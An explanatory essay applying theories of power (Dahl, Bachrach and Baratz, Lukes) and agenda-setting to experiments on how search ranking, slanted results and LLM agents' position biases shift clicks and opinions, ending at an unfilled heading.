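# How search engines, feeds and language models set agendas and shift opinions: the measured effects

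## The three faces of power and how an experiment could detect them

Search engines, social-media feeds and language models select and order much of what people read. A search engine ranks web pages for a query, a feed ranks posts, and a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) writes an answer or suggests the next words to someone typing. Experimenters have measured how these systems affect clicks and opinions. Decades before the systems existed, political theorists developed terms for asking when such effects amount to power. They distinguish three "faces" of power: winning an open dispute, controlling what comes up for dispute, and shaping what people want so that no dispute arises.

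Suppose a town council is about to vote on closing the high street to cars. A café owner there searches for whether such closures hurt shops, reads the top result, which argues that they do, and tells a pollster the next day that she opposes the closure. A researcher studying the first face of power would record what each side wanted from the council and which side won. The search matters to that researcher only if it affected the outcome. A researcher studying the second face would look at what the café owner did not consider, such as the lower results she never opened, a weekend-only closure, or the rising rents she might otherwise have thought more pressing. A researcher studying the third face would ask whether she would have opposed the closure without that article, whether she noticed why it ranked first, and whether she still opposes the closure a month later. If closed streets in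 fact bring cafés more customers, that researcher would also ask whether she has come to want something that is bad for her.

### Winning the open decision

The first face has its clearest statement in the work of Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), begins from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, and then puts a number on it. Write p₁ for the probability that B responds in a certain way when A acts, and p₂ for the probability of the same response when A does nothing. The amount of A's power is the difference:

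M = p₁ − p₂

Dahl's example is a student named Jones, who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl asks him to read it and the chance stays at one in a hundred, M is zero, and asking gives Dahl no power over Jones's holiday reading. If Dahl threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, M is 0.98.

Dahl pointed out that the formula doesn't refer to what A intended. He also saw no valid way to combine the size of the shift, the number of people and the range of behaviour into one scale. For example, he could get ten students to a Friday afternoon exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought any answer to who had more power would be arbitrary. The same problem arises when comparing a tiny shift among millions of searchers with a large one among a few hundred.

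Dahl went on to study decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations in New Haven for *Who Governs?* (1961). Lukes (2005) describes the procedure in *Power*. For each decision, Dahl noted who had initiated the proposal that passed, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals had failed. He then counted successes and defeats, and ranked the people with the largest share of the successes as the most influential. Different people won on different issues, so Dahl and his colleagues, the "pluralists", concluded that no single elite ran the town.

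The method requires open conflict, because the researcher has nothing to count when nobody objects. Nelson Polsby, another pluralist, thought a direct clash between actors was the closest thing in social life to an experimental test of who can affect outcomes.

### What never comes to a vote

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz agreed that winning open decisions is power but objected that Dahl had looked at little else. They reexamined his evidence from New Haven, where the mayor was skilled at estimating what the Citizens Action Commission would support, and the commission neither initiated nor vetoed anything. Dahl took this as a sign that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the same record would fit a commission so powerful that the mayor proposed nothing it would think worth opposing. Counting successes and defeats cannot show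 which explanation is right.

*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) named the missing part "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by shaping a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. The result is a nondecision, a matter that nobody raises because something keeps them from raising it. The people who benefit need not know they are doing this. If nobody has ever seriously challenged their position, they may never have had reason to notice their dominance.

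Bachrach and Baratz wanted to widen the study of power, but their 1963 article defines the word narrowly. A has power over B only if their values conflict, B complies, and B fears some deprivation that A can threaten. In their example, an armed sentry orders a stranger to halt. If the stranger halts because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun made no difference, and the case is one of authority. On this definition the operator of a search engine has no power over the café owner, since nobody has threatened her. If the ranking steered her without her knowledge, that would be manipulation, which Bachrach and Baratz class as force because the manipulated person has no choice left. Lukes points out that their later book, *Power and Poverty* (1970), also uses "power" broadly, for every form of successful control of one party by another, which is the sense that makes the question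 about search engines worth asking.

They did keep one demand from the pluralists: evidence of conflict. In the 1970 book the researcher has to find people with grievances, voiced or hidden, that the political system shuts out. If there is no sign of any, the researcher must presume that people really do agree. Even so, *Nondecisions and Power*, a critique from 1975, objected that *Nondecisions and Power* (1975)

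 saw little help for empirical research in their approach, which drew attention to the minutiae of political action.

In the café owner's case, there is a nondecision only if somebody has a complaint about rents and something keeps that complaint from coming up. An article about rents sitting low on the page is not enough.

### Agenda-setting

Communication researchers use "agenda" in a milder sense. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw asked whether the news influences which issues people consider important, not what they think about those issues. They took the distinction from Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press often fails at telling people what to think but does very well at telling them what to think about.

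During the 1968 presidential campaign, McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet definitely decided how to vote. Each voter named the issues they saw as key, regardless of what the candidates were saying. Over roughly the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw coded the political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television news programmes that served those voters. They classed items as major or minor by length and position. For example, any of the first three stories in a broadcast counted as major. Across the main issues, the voters' emphasis correlated with the emphasis in major items at 0.967 and in minor items at 0.979, where 1 would be a perfect match.

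Those coefficients are startling, but they seem to rest on very few points, because the tables name only five issues (foreign policy, law and order, fiscal policy, public welfare and civil rights). McCombs and Shaw acknowledge that a correlation does not prove the effect. Voters and editors might both have been reacting to the same events, or editors might have been following their readers. McCombs and Shaw thought both explanations unlikely, because few voters see a campaign at first hand and journalists and audiences tend to disagree about what is newsworthy.

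Agenda-setting can happen without persuasion. The café owner may come to think that cars are the most important issue of the year and remain just as undecided about them. Agenda-setting also differs from exclusion in Bachrach and Baratz's sense. An issue can slip from second to fifth on people's lists without anybody having a grievance or blocking one. An issue can also top everyone's list and never reach the council because the rules of procedure keep it off the agenda.

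The line between agenda-setting and persuasion has become less clear since 1972. In *Agenda-Setting Research*, Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe how the field expanded from the prominence of issues to the prominence of their attributes, which brought it closer to the study of framing. If coverage of street closures makes lost trade their most prominent attribute, people may well think worse of closures. An experimenter who wants to separate the two effects has to ask people one question about how much the issue matters and another about which side they take.

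### Shaping what people want

Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that Bachrach and Baratz did not go far enough, because they treated the absence of complaint as agreement. A can get B to act against B's wishes, but A can also shape those wishes, which leaves no conflict to observe. People may accept their place because they cannot imagine an alternative, because it looks natural, or because they believe it is good for them. Lukes lists the control of information, the mass media and socialization as everyday ways to shape people's wishes. The 2005 edition of his book reprints the 1974 text almost unaltered and adds two chapters.

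When there is no open conflict, Lukes uses people's real interests to distinguish power from ordinary agreement. He calls a conflict latent when the interests of those who exercise power contradict the real interests of those they exclude, even if the excluded never express those interests or know of them. He insists that claims about real interests rest on hypotheses that evidence can support or refute. Polsby had already rejected the idea of real interests because an analyst who assigns interests to people can diagnose "false consciousness" whenever they disagree with him. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) reports a related criticism, that Lukes defines interests by hypothetical desires.

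In 2005 Lukes withdrew part of his definition. He had written that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. He now called this a mistake, because power is a capacity that its holder may never need to use, and a person can be powerful by advancing the interests of others. He had described domination, which is only one kind of power. He also conceded that he had treated each party's interests as unified, when everyone has several interests that conflict, as the café owner does in wanting customers, clean air and somewhere to park.

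Not every case of quiet acceptance belongs to the third face. Lukes reproduces the sociologist Charles Tilly's checklist of reasons why people comply with arrangements that hurt them. They may be resisting in secret, getting something in return, or lacking the means to rebel. Lukes ties the third face to a different reason on the list, which is that people are unaware of their true interests.

### From faces to measurements

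None of these texts describes an experiment on a person at a screen. Each does suggest questions that such an experiment could answer.

| Face of power | Question | What an experimenter can record |
|---|---|---|
| First | Did one side win a decision against another side's open opposition? | Each side's preferences beforehand, then the outcome |
| Second | Did the system change what people saw? | Items on screen, clicks, reading time |
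| Second | Did it change which options they considered? | The options people list, unprompted, before they choose |
| Second | Did it change which issues they ranked as important? | Rankings of issues, separate from opinions on them |
| Third | Did views or wants change? | The difference in answers from a group that saw something else |
| Third | Did people notice? | Open questions about the material, before any explanation |
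| Third | Did the change last? | The same questions again, weeks or months later |
| Third | Did it run against their interests? | Goals people stated beforehand, or their choice once they have fuller information |

A change in clicks is the weakest evidence for the second face of power, because the café owner could learn about the weekend closures from her neighbours without ever opening the article. Asking her to list the options gives a better measure of what she considered. To show a nondecision, a researcher would have to find a demand that someone did not raise but otherwise would have.

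A shift in stated opinion is the easiest sign of the third face to measure, but it is only partial evidence. A resident who turns against a street closure may have learned something true, if closures do hurt shops. She may also be repeating the last thing she read, and answer differently later, or be giving the answer she thinks the pollster wants. Even if her opinion is sincere and lasting, it concerns one street, and Lukes meant something broader, the perceptions and preferences that lead people to accept their role in the existing order.

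In their 1970 book, Bachrach and Baratz define manipulation as compliance by someone who doesn't recognize the source of the demand or its exact nature, so it matters whether she noticed. If she saw that a car-park company had paid for the article to appear first and still found its argument convincing, "manipulation" seems like the wrong word. The test of interests is the hardest. An experimenter can ask people beforehand what they care about, or show them the other side later and see whether they change back. Both methods give only proxies for real interests, and scholars dispute whether anything better is possible.

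A finding of no change is also hard to interpret. Both groups in an experiment grew up with much the same schools, newspapers and search engines, so comparing them measures only the effect of additional exposure. If long exposure had already shaped what everybody wants, the experiment would find no difference between the groups.

### Random assignment and the units of effect

Calculating Dahl's M requires two probabilities, and the second, the probability that the outcome would have happened anyway, is usually unknown outside an experiment. Dahl and two colleagues faced this problem when they ranked 34 United States senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. No record showed what the Senate did when a given senator stayed idle, so they used each senator's vote as a sign of what he had worked for beforehand. A senator who waited, guessed which side would win and voted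 with it would therefore rank as highly influential, a flaw Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. McCombs and Shaw's correlation has a similar weakness, because it could also arise if editors followed their readers.

Random assignment supplies the missing comparison by letting chance determine who sees which version of a page. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics and everything nobody thought to measure, so any later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the version they saw.

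Say that 2,000 townspeople take part. A computer randomly assigns 1,000 of them to a results page with an article in favour of closing the street at the top, and the other 1,000 to a page with the same articles in shuffled order. Afterwards, 460 people in the first group and 400 in the second support the closure. Support is 46% against 40%, a difference of 6 percentage points, so Dahl's M is 0.06. The first page also produced 15% more supporters, since 60 is 15% of 400. This relative increase depends heavily on the starting point. A rise from 5% to 11% is also 6 points, but it is an increase of 120%.

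Any two groups will differ somewhat by chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) runs from about 2 to 10 points. With 100 in each and the same percentages, it would run from about −8 to 20, and the experimenter could not rule out that the page had no effect.

Now suppose that 250 people in the first group never opened the page. Dropping them could make the two groups less comparable, because people who skip a page about street closures may be the ones who care least about the subject. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the full groups as chance assigned them, whether or not people opened the page, so it stays at 6 points. It measures the effect of offering people the page. If the assignment made no difference to the 250, the average effect on the 750 who did open the page was 6 ÷ 0.75, or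 8 points.

Many surveys ask for a rating instead of a yes or no. Suppose people rate the closure from 0 to 100, and the group averages are 54 and 50. Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how widely the answers spread. The standard deviation (s.d.) measures that spread, roughly the distance of a typical answer from the average. If it is 20, the effect is 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2 s.d. Cohen's d, which carries the name of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, is this same ratio, usually with a standard deviation pooled from both groups:

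d = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) ÷ s.d.

If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the average member of the first group scores higher than about 58% of the second group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare results from a 100-point scale with results from a 7-point one. It also makes d depend on who took part. Among people who largely agree to begin with, with an s.d. of 10, the same 4-point difference would give a d of 0.4.

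## How the order of search results directs clicks

When the café owner types her question about street closures, the search engine returns a ranked list. She starts at or near the top, looks at a few titles, and clicks one or gives up. The position effect is how much an article's place on the list changes her chance of clicking it, if the article stays the same.

In one set of product-search records, *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) reports a click incidence of 0.165 for the first item and 0.040 for the tenth. Search engines are designed to put the best items first, so some of this fourfold drop may come from worse products further down, and click counts alone cannot separate that from the effect of position.

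### The examination model

To pull the two causes apart, researchers usually start from the "examination hypothesis", which *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) credits to Richardson and colleagues, with a formal version by Craswell and colleagues. A person clicks a result only if she examines it and also finds it relevant:

P(click) = P(position examined) × P(item clicked once examined)

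In the simplest version, the first factor depends only on the position and the second only on the item.

Suppose a search returns two equally good articles, one reporting that closures reduce shops' trade and the other that they increase it. Searchers examine the first result 80% of the time and the second 40%, and they click either article half the time they examine it. The top article then gets a click in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of searches and the lower one in 20%. If the engine swaps them, the article that moves down loses half its clicks and the one that moves up gets twice as many, though neither article has changed.

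Suppose instead that the first article is better, so that 60% of those who examine it click, against 40% for the second. In the original order, 48% of searchers click the first article and 16% click the second. Judged by clicks alone, the first would seem three times as appealing, when it is only one and a half times as appealing. If the two swap places, the better article gets clicks from 24% of searchers and the worse one from 32%.

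*Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) describes the cascade model alongside the examination hypothesis. In the cascade model, a searcher works down the list and stops at the first click, so a result's chance of being clicked depends on the results above it as well as on its own position. Later variants allow several clicks or, as *Eliminating Search Intent Bias in Learning to Rank* (2020) explains, make the chance that a searcher examines a result depend on how far down the list the last click was.

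Some of the early evidence came from the mid-2000s, when Thorsten Joachims, Bing Pan and their colleagues used eye-tracking to record where people looked on results pages. In some conditions they swapped or reversed the results, and people still favoured those at the top. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, cite this literature for two biases, position bias and "trust bias", in which people click a high result because they trust the engine's judgement. Trust bias doesn't fit the simple formula, because it makes the second factor depend on position as well. An experiment that swaps results measures the combined effect of both biases, so it doesn't need to separate them.

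### Rearranging results on Google and Bing

The experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues grew out of an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service. Google had moved rival services down the results, often by several places, and shown its own in eye-catching boxes. The European Court of Justice upheld the Commission's decision in 2024. The dispute depended partly on how many clicks such changes redirect, and Google had challenged the Commission's analysis of this.

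Because outsiders can't change Google's ranking, the researchers wrote a Chrome extension, Powermeter, that changed what participants' browsers displayed. It hid each results page before it appeared, picked an arrangement at random, moved or hid items to match, and then revealed the page, usually in about 40 milliseconds. Participants typed their own everyday searches. If someone reloaded a page or repeated a query, the arrangement stayed the same.

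The changes were deliberately small. In some searches the extension kept the original order, and in others it swapped two of the top three ordinary results, or hid the shopping box or the adverts. A Bing experiment in the Commission's investigation had ended after a week because users were sensitive to the poorer results. In a first round of tests with Powermeter, nothing in users' feedback suggested that they had noticed the changes.

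Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when knowing about the study might have affected their behaviour, and clicks where the extension could not reliably identify the items on the page. That left 45,625 clicks, 98.9% of them on Google.

On Google, the top result's share of clicks fell from 43% to 24% when it swapped places with the second result. That is a loss of 19 percentage points (M = 0.19 in Dahl's terms), or 44% of its clicks, though the paper's introduction gives 42%.

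| Change to the Google page | Searches compared | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| First and second results swapped | All | First result: 44% |
| First and third results swapped | All | First result: more than 50% |
| Second and third results swapped | All | Second result: 39% |
| Shopping box added | Those with a shopping box | First result: 23% |
| Adverts and box added | Those with a shopping box | First result: 44% |
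| Box added and first two results swapped | Those with a shopping box | First result: 53% |
| Adverts and box added and first two results swapped | Those with a shopping box | First result: 66% |

Powermeter could hide a box but not add one, so for the last four rows the researchers treated the page with the box hidden as the starting point and the normal page as the change. Where a shopping box appeared, it took 22.4% of the clicks, mostly from ordinary results. Adverts took close to 30% where they appeared. The figures for combined changes are the least reliable, because shopping boxes appeared in only 3.2% of the recorded events, which amounts to fewer than 2,000 clicks spread over seven versions of the page. Google now also places AI summaries on the page, and these draw clicks away from the links too.

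Whichever result was first got the most clicks on average. Quality also mattered. Google's own first choice drew more clicks in the top position than either of the other two results did when the extension put them there. There was also a sign of the cascade when the first and third results swapped places. The second result gained clicks without moving, presumably because the weaker article above it satisfied fewer people.

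The effect was larger for searches with more candidate results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues suspect that the top results on such searches are closer in quality, so their order matters more. They don't claim that having more candidates causes the larger effect, because they did not assign the number of candidates at random. The effect of a swap looked even larger on Bing, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

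These numbers may not hold beyond the 85 participants, who were acquaintances and contacts the researchers had approached personally or by email, and who knew what the study was for. The averages were also taken over searches, so heavy searchers counted for more than light ones. However, the Commission had reported a loss of similar size for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, using different data. Neither figure covers a ranking that stays bad for months, in which case people might learn to scroll further or change search engines.

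### Performative power

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use these clicks to put a lower limit on what they call performative power, the extent to which a platform can change what its users do by changing its algorithm. It takes a set A of alternative arrangements, a population Q of searches and an outcome z. If a₀ is the current arrangement, performative power is

PP = sup over a in A of (1/|Q|) × Σ E|z(q, a₀) − z(q, a)|

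where the sum runs over every search q in Q. In words, for each alternative, take the expected change in outcome for every search, ignore whether the change is up or down, and average. The power is the largest average that any alternative in the set can produce ("sup" is short for supremum, in effect the maximum). Here z is 1 if the person clicks the result that Google currently ranks first, and 0 otherwise.

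Nobody can observe the same search under two arrangements, so the experiment gives only the difference between group averages. This difference can understate the effect, because gained clicks offset lost ones, but it cannot overstate it. If moving the top result down in 1,000 searches lost it 250 clicks and gained it 60 from people who skip whatever comes first, the measured difference would be a net loss of 190 clicks, or 0.19 per search. But the move would have changed what happened in 310 searches, so its true effect would be 0.31. When swaps of two places were allowed, the measured drop in the click rate was 27 percentage points, so performative power over these searches is at least 0.27. *Performative Prediction* (2023) adds that this reasoning holds only if changing the page for one user does not affect what other users do.

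The number depends heavily on which alternatives the investigator includes in A. If A included deleting the top result, the lower limit would rise to 0.43, that result's entire share of clicks. The number also depends on the outcome measured. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a hypothetical case to extend the estimate from clicks on Google to a shopping site's total traffic. If 80% of the site's referrals come from Google, 70% of those arrive while the site ranks first or second, and a change of arrangement removes about 53% of the affected clicks, then Google can redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or roughly 30%, of the site's traffic.

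The definition of performative power, like that of Dahl's M, doesn't include anyone's intentions. It doesn't include anyone's interests either, so an engine would have just as much performative power if it moved every searcher towards better information.

### What searchers choose for themselves

Another browser study seems to point the other way. In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, a 2022 preprint of work that *Nature* published in 2023, Robertson, Green and colleagues compared what Google showed people with what they went on to read. Their browser extension saved the results pages that appeared on participants' screens during the 2018 and 2020 United States election cycles. The preprint covers pages from 276 people in the first wave and 459 in the second, while a Northeastern University news report on the study gives 275 and 418.

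The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only Democrats in a large panel of Twitter users shared it, to 1, if only Republicans did. In 2020 the gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats was 0.037 in the news Google showed them, 0.096 in the results they followed, and 0.134 in all the news they visited, through Google or otherwise. In 2018 the gaps were 0.062, 0.106 and 0.206. A gap of 0.134 is the distance between Fox News and Breitbart. The small gaps in what Google showed people shrank or became inconsistent once the researchers accounted for demographics and search terms.

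Robertson and colleagues conclude that users encounter partisan and unreliable news more because of their own choices than because of Google's algorithm. They acknowledge that they collected only the first page of results on desktop computers, and that they scored whole sites, so they would miss a slanted article on a balanced site.

Their conclusion concerns differences between groups of users. If everyone gets the same ranking, it can direct everyone's clicks without creating such differences. Suppose Democrats and Republicans both see a left-leaning article above a right-leaning one, with the earlier examination rates of 80% and 40%. When they examine an article, they click it 60% of the time if it suits their side and 30% if it doesn't. Democrats click the left-leaning article in 48% of searches and the other in 12%, so the left-leaning article gets 80% of their clicks. Republicans click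 each article in 24% of searches, so it gets half of theirs. Swapping the articles lowers its share by 30 percentage points in both groups, to 50% among Democrats and 20% among Republicans.

With the results in either order, both parties saw the same page, but their clicks still differed by 30 points. That difference came from users' choices, and Robertson and colleagues' comparison would detect it. Swapping the order also shifted each party's clicks by 30 points, but Robertson and colleagues would not detect this shift because they never varied the order. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did vary the order, but they knew nothing about their participants' politics, so they could not compare the parties.

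Seeing the same search results can lead people with different politics to visit the same news sites. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that news sites' visitors were more politically mixed when they came through Google. The average variance in readers' political alignment was 3.59 with Google and 2.92 without it. People choose when to use a search engine, though, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of news they search for.

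### AI agents that choose from a list

AI agents, language models that search, open pages or buy things for a user, now make some of these choices. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, tested whether position affects what agents buy. They used a mock online shop with eight products in two rows of four, shuffling positions, prices and ratings at random. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. A product that Claude bought 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would sell about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to change this. An update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so sellers could lose a good position even if the page stayed the same.

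The size of the effect varies widely in other tests. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), a hotel listed outside the first slot lost only 2 to 4 points on average, but about 26 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash. When *Advertising to Agents* (2026) offered models two neutrally described software tools, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models chose the first one in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude chose it in only 21%. Order mattered most in that test when the descriptions gave the agent no basis for choosing. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found the same tendency in a shopping agent, which picked the first option in 56.3% of trials overall and about 65% when the other cues were weak. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), the models' preference for early positions grew with the number of options.

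The most informative of these experiments records each step, which is necessary for testing the examination model. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models questions about invented people and events, with a document supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer on the same results page. Putting the wrong one first raised the rate of wrong answers by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points in nine of the ten models. Among recent models, the increase was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers gave the models all the evidence in full, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten. This suggests that order matters mainly when an agent has to decide what to open, although full text also makes the task easier, which could explain part of the difference.

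*CITECHOICE* (2026) examined which sources an AI search system cites. Swapping two results appeared to make a 16-point difference when the higher position was the first, but the effect was near zero in a new set of 56 pairs. Ranking first also doesn't guarantee that a page will be read. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested two models with a page containing the right answer placed at the top of the first results, and they still opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the episodes.

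When a list ranks items by earlier choices, its order can reinforce itself. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents pick and recommend unfamiliar songs, one agent after another. When the agents saw how many recommendations each song had, their choices moved away from those they made independently. Sorting the list by those counts moved their choices further away in 12 of 13 models. The design was based on the 2006 Music Lab experiment, in which human listeners' choices also became more unequal and less predictable when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

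Opening a page does not always mean accepting what it says. In the 58 trials where the wrong document came first and Claude Opus 5 opened the right one anyway, it never gave the wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong answer in 66% of such trials. Xiao and Yu could measure this because they recorded both the documents and the answers. Powermeter recorded only which item a person clicked, and to protect privacy it stored neither the query nor the site. Its data show that whoever orders the page controls much of what people attend to, which is the first condition for the second face of power, but not what people thought after the page loaded.

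## How slanted search results and suggestions shift opinions

The psychologist Robert Epstein and his co-author Ronald Robertson reported five randomized experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015). They asked people whom they would vote for, let them search, and asked again. In each experiment, putting the pages that favoured a candidate at the top raised the number of people who said they would vote for that candidate. Epstein and Robertson called this the search engine manipulation effect.

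### Five experiments with a mock search engine

For each of the first three experiments, Epstein and Robertson recruited 102 people around San Diego and asked them about the 2010 election in Australia. Few knew anything about the candidates, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, so they could stand in for undecided voters. Each participant read two short biographies, rated the candidates and said whom they would choose if they had to vote that day. They could then use Kadoodle, a mock search engine that offered 30 real web pages, six to a screen, for up to 15 minutes. Afterwards they answered the same questions.

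Everyone could open the same 30 pages, and only the order differed. Three independent observers had rated how far each page favoured either candidate. One group saw the pro-Gillard pages first, the neutral ones in the middle and the pro-Abbott ones last. A second group saw the reverse, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. As on real search engines, people clicked on the top results most and spent the most time reading them, so the first group mostly read pages that favoured Gillard.

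A first screen of results that praises only one candidate is easy to spot, so in the second experiment the researchers masked the slant by swapping the fourth result with the 27th. This put one page favoring the other candidate among the first six. In the third experiment, they swapped the third result with the 28th. They then asked people whether anything about the rankings had bothered them, and checked the written answers for signs that they had noticed the bias. They left the word "bias" out of the question because leading questions prompt people to report things they hadn't noticed. They acknowledge that they probably missed some people who did notice.

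The fourth experiment repeated the third with 2,100 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The fifth took place during the campaign for India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 undecided voters. It used three biased rankings, one each for Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi, and had no neutral ranking.

| Experiment | People who saw a slanted order | Chose the favoured candidate, before and after | MP | Gain in percentage points | Showed no sign of noticing |
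|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no mask | 68 | 31, then 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 75% |
| San Diego, mild mask | 68 | 30, then 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 85% |
| San Diego, stronger mask | 68 | 30, then 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 100% |
| United States, online | 1,400 | 701, then 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 91.4% |
| India, during the campaign | 2,150 | 728, then 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 99.5% |

### What manipulation power measures

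MP stands for manipulation power, which the 2015 paper called vote manipulation power. If x people in the slanted groups chose the favoured side before the search and x′ chose it afterwards, then

MP = (x′ − x) ÷ x

In the online experiment, MP is (961 − 701) ÷ 701, or 37.1%. The gain of 260 people is 18.6% of the 1,400 who saw a slanted order, so 37.1% is not the share of voters who changed their minds. MP is about twice the 18.6% because it divides the gain by only the 701 people who favoured the promoted candidate to begin with, about half of the group.

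The difference is easy to lose in retelling. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's series, describes the 2015 experiments as showing that slanted results can shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". The 80% is an MP, and it comes from one subgroup of the online sample, people who called themselves moderate Republicans. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 62.5% to 97.5%. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, points out that anyone who checks enough subgroups will find an extreme one by chance. (She places the figure in the Indian study, which is a mistake.)

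The MP calculation also leaves out the control group. In the online experiment, Gillard's support rose from 333 to 377 among the 700 people who saw the neutral order, so reading about her helped her whatever the order. She gained 172 votes in the group whose results favoured her, but perhaps 44 of those would have come anyway. Abbott gained only 88 in his group, but without the slant he would probably have lost about 44. Adding the two groups together cancels out this drift towards Gillard, so the total is still 260. The drift therefore doesn't affect the combined MP when there are two options and the groups are equal in size, but it does distort an MP calculated for one direction alone.

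Another problem with the small San Diego groups is that, in the third experiment, only 30 of the 68 people in the slanted groups happened to prefer the favoured candidate before searching, which left unusual room for a rise. Comparing votes after the search gives a weaker result, with no significant difference between the three groups. Gillard got 22 of 34 votes in the group shown the pro-Gillard order and 15 of 34 in the control group, but Abbott got 19 of 34 in both his own group and the control group. The online experiment gives much stronger evidence. A favourable order raised Gillard's vote by 16 points and Abbott's by 21, compared with the neutral order.

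The Indian study came closest to a real election, and its effect was far smaller. Participants were surveyed during a campaign and rated their familiarity with the candidates at about 8 out of 10. Familiarity seemed to matter in the American online sample too, where MP was 38.7% for people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% for those who said they knew more. Zweig recalculates the Indian shifts as a share of everyone in each group and gets between 2% and 4%, depending on the candidate. The study had no neutral group, so we can't tell how much of each candidate's gain would have happened anyway.

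### How large an election margin could it decide?

Epstein and Robertson turn MP into a claim about elections with a short formula. Let i be the share of voters with internet access and u the share of those who are undecided. The largest winning margin that a slanted ranking could overturn in a two-candidate race is

W = i × u × MP

In their example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and MP is 25%, so W is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 2%. An electorate of one million would have 80,000 undecided voters online, with 40,000 leaning each way. An MP of 25% raises the favoured candidate's share of them to 50,000 and cuts the rival's to 30,000. The 10,000 people who switch change the gap between the candidates by 20,000 votes, which is 2% of the electorate.

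Zweig objects that MP adds together shifts towards opposing candidates, while a real manipulator would push voters towards only one. Next to the formula, Epstein and Robertson describe MP as "the proportion of those undecided voters who can be swayed", and she is right that it isn't. But I × u × MP gives the correct margin when there are two candidates and the undecided start evenly split, because each voter who switches changes the margin by two votes.

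The formula's inputs are more doubtful than its arithmetic. It assumes that everyone with internet access looks up the candidates on the slanted engine, that the shift lasts until polling day, that undecided voters are as likely to vote as everyone else, and that rival campaigns and news coverage don't reverse the effect. It also assumes that the slant works equally well whichever candidate it favours, and that a real ranking could be about as one-sided as Kadoodle's.

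Epstein and Robertson think an MP of at least 20% should be fairly easy to reach in real elections. In India they measured 10.6%, which they raised to 19.8% by removing 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. The counts imply that another 133 had moved towards that candidate. Removing everyone who moved away leaves only people who stayed put or moved towards the candidate, so the figure has to rise. They justify the removal by arguing that a search company could identify such voters in advance and show them something else, but they didn't test whether anyone can.

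With the unadjusted Indian MP, the same example gives a margin of about 0.85%, from 0.42% of the electorate changing sides. That could still decide a race as close as Gillard and Abbott's, which was won by 0.24%. Epstein and Robertson call the effect of Fox News small compared with theirs. By one estimate, the channel's arrival in American towns shifted 0.4% to 0.7% of votes to conservative candidates. But they are comparing votes cast with answers given minutes after reading, and only by undecided people. When both effects are expressed as shares of all voters, using the Indian figure, they are about the same size.

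In his Senate testimony, Epstein went much further. He said Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016 and could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million in 2024 if nobody monitored it. The experiments alone can't support these totals, because the researchers created the slant in each one. The totals would also require evidence that Google's actual results were slanted that way, that undecided voters saw them, and that the laboratory effect holds in real elections. Epstein says his monitoring of what appears on volunteers' screens has found extreme political bias. Robertson's later browser study can't settle whether Google's results are slanted, because it would miss a slant that appeared in everyone's results.

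### People who notice, and people who get a warning

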